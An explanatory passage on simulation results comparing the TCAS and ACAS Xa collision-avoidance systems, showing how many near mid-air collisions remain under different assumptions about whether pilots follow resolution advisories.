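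The table shows how many NMACs still occurred in encounters that would all have ended in an NMAC without a collision-avoidance system. Each range covers both systems and four types of flight path.

| Pilot behaviour | NMACs remaining |
|---|---|
| Both crews always give the standard response | 0 to 0.39% |
| Each crew has a 10% chance of ignoring all its RAs | 1.03 to 2.11% |
| Each crew has a 10% chance of ignoring the first RA, but usually follows a later one | 0.12 to 0.95% |

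The last two rows also include random variation in delay and acceleration. On its own, that variation increased the risk by 13 to 30% for TCAS in encounters with turns or changes of vertical speed. For ACAS Xa, the increase was 34 to 600%, although the largest percentages started from very low risks. With variable responses, ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in encounters that combined turns with changes of vertical speed, and better in encounters with only one of the two.

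These results do not overturn EUROCONTROL's, because the Dutch encounters were not weighted by how often they occur in real airspace. Encounters on straight paths are much more common than those in which aircraft turn and level off at the same time. But the results show that ACAS Xa's advantage varies with the pilot model, and that the choice between the two systems matters far less than whether crews respond.

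Both crews ignore their RAs in 1% of encounters, so at least 1% of the NMACs must remain in the second row. The third row is lower because the simulation assumes that 90% of the crews that ignore the first RA follow the next one. There is little evidence from real flights for that figure.
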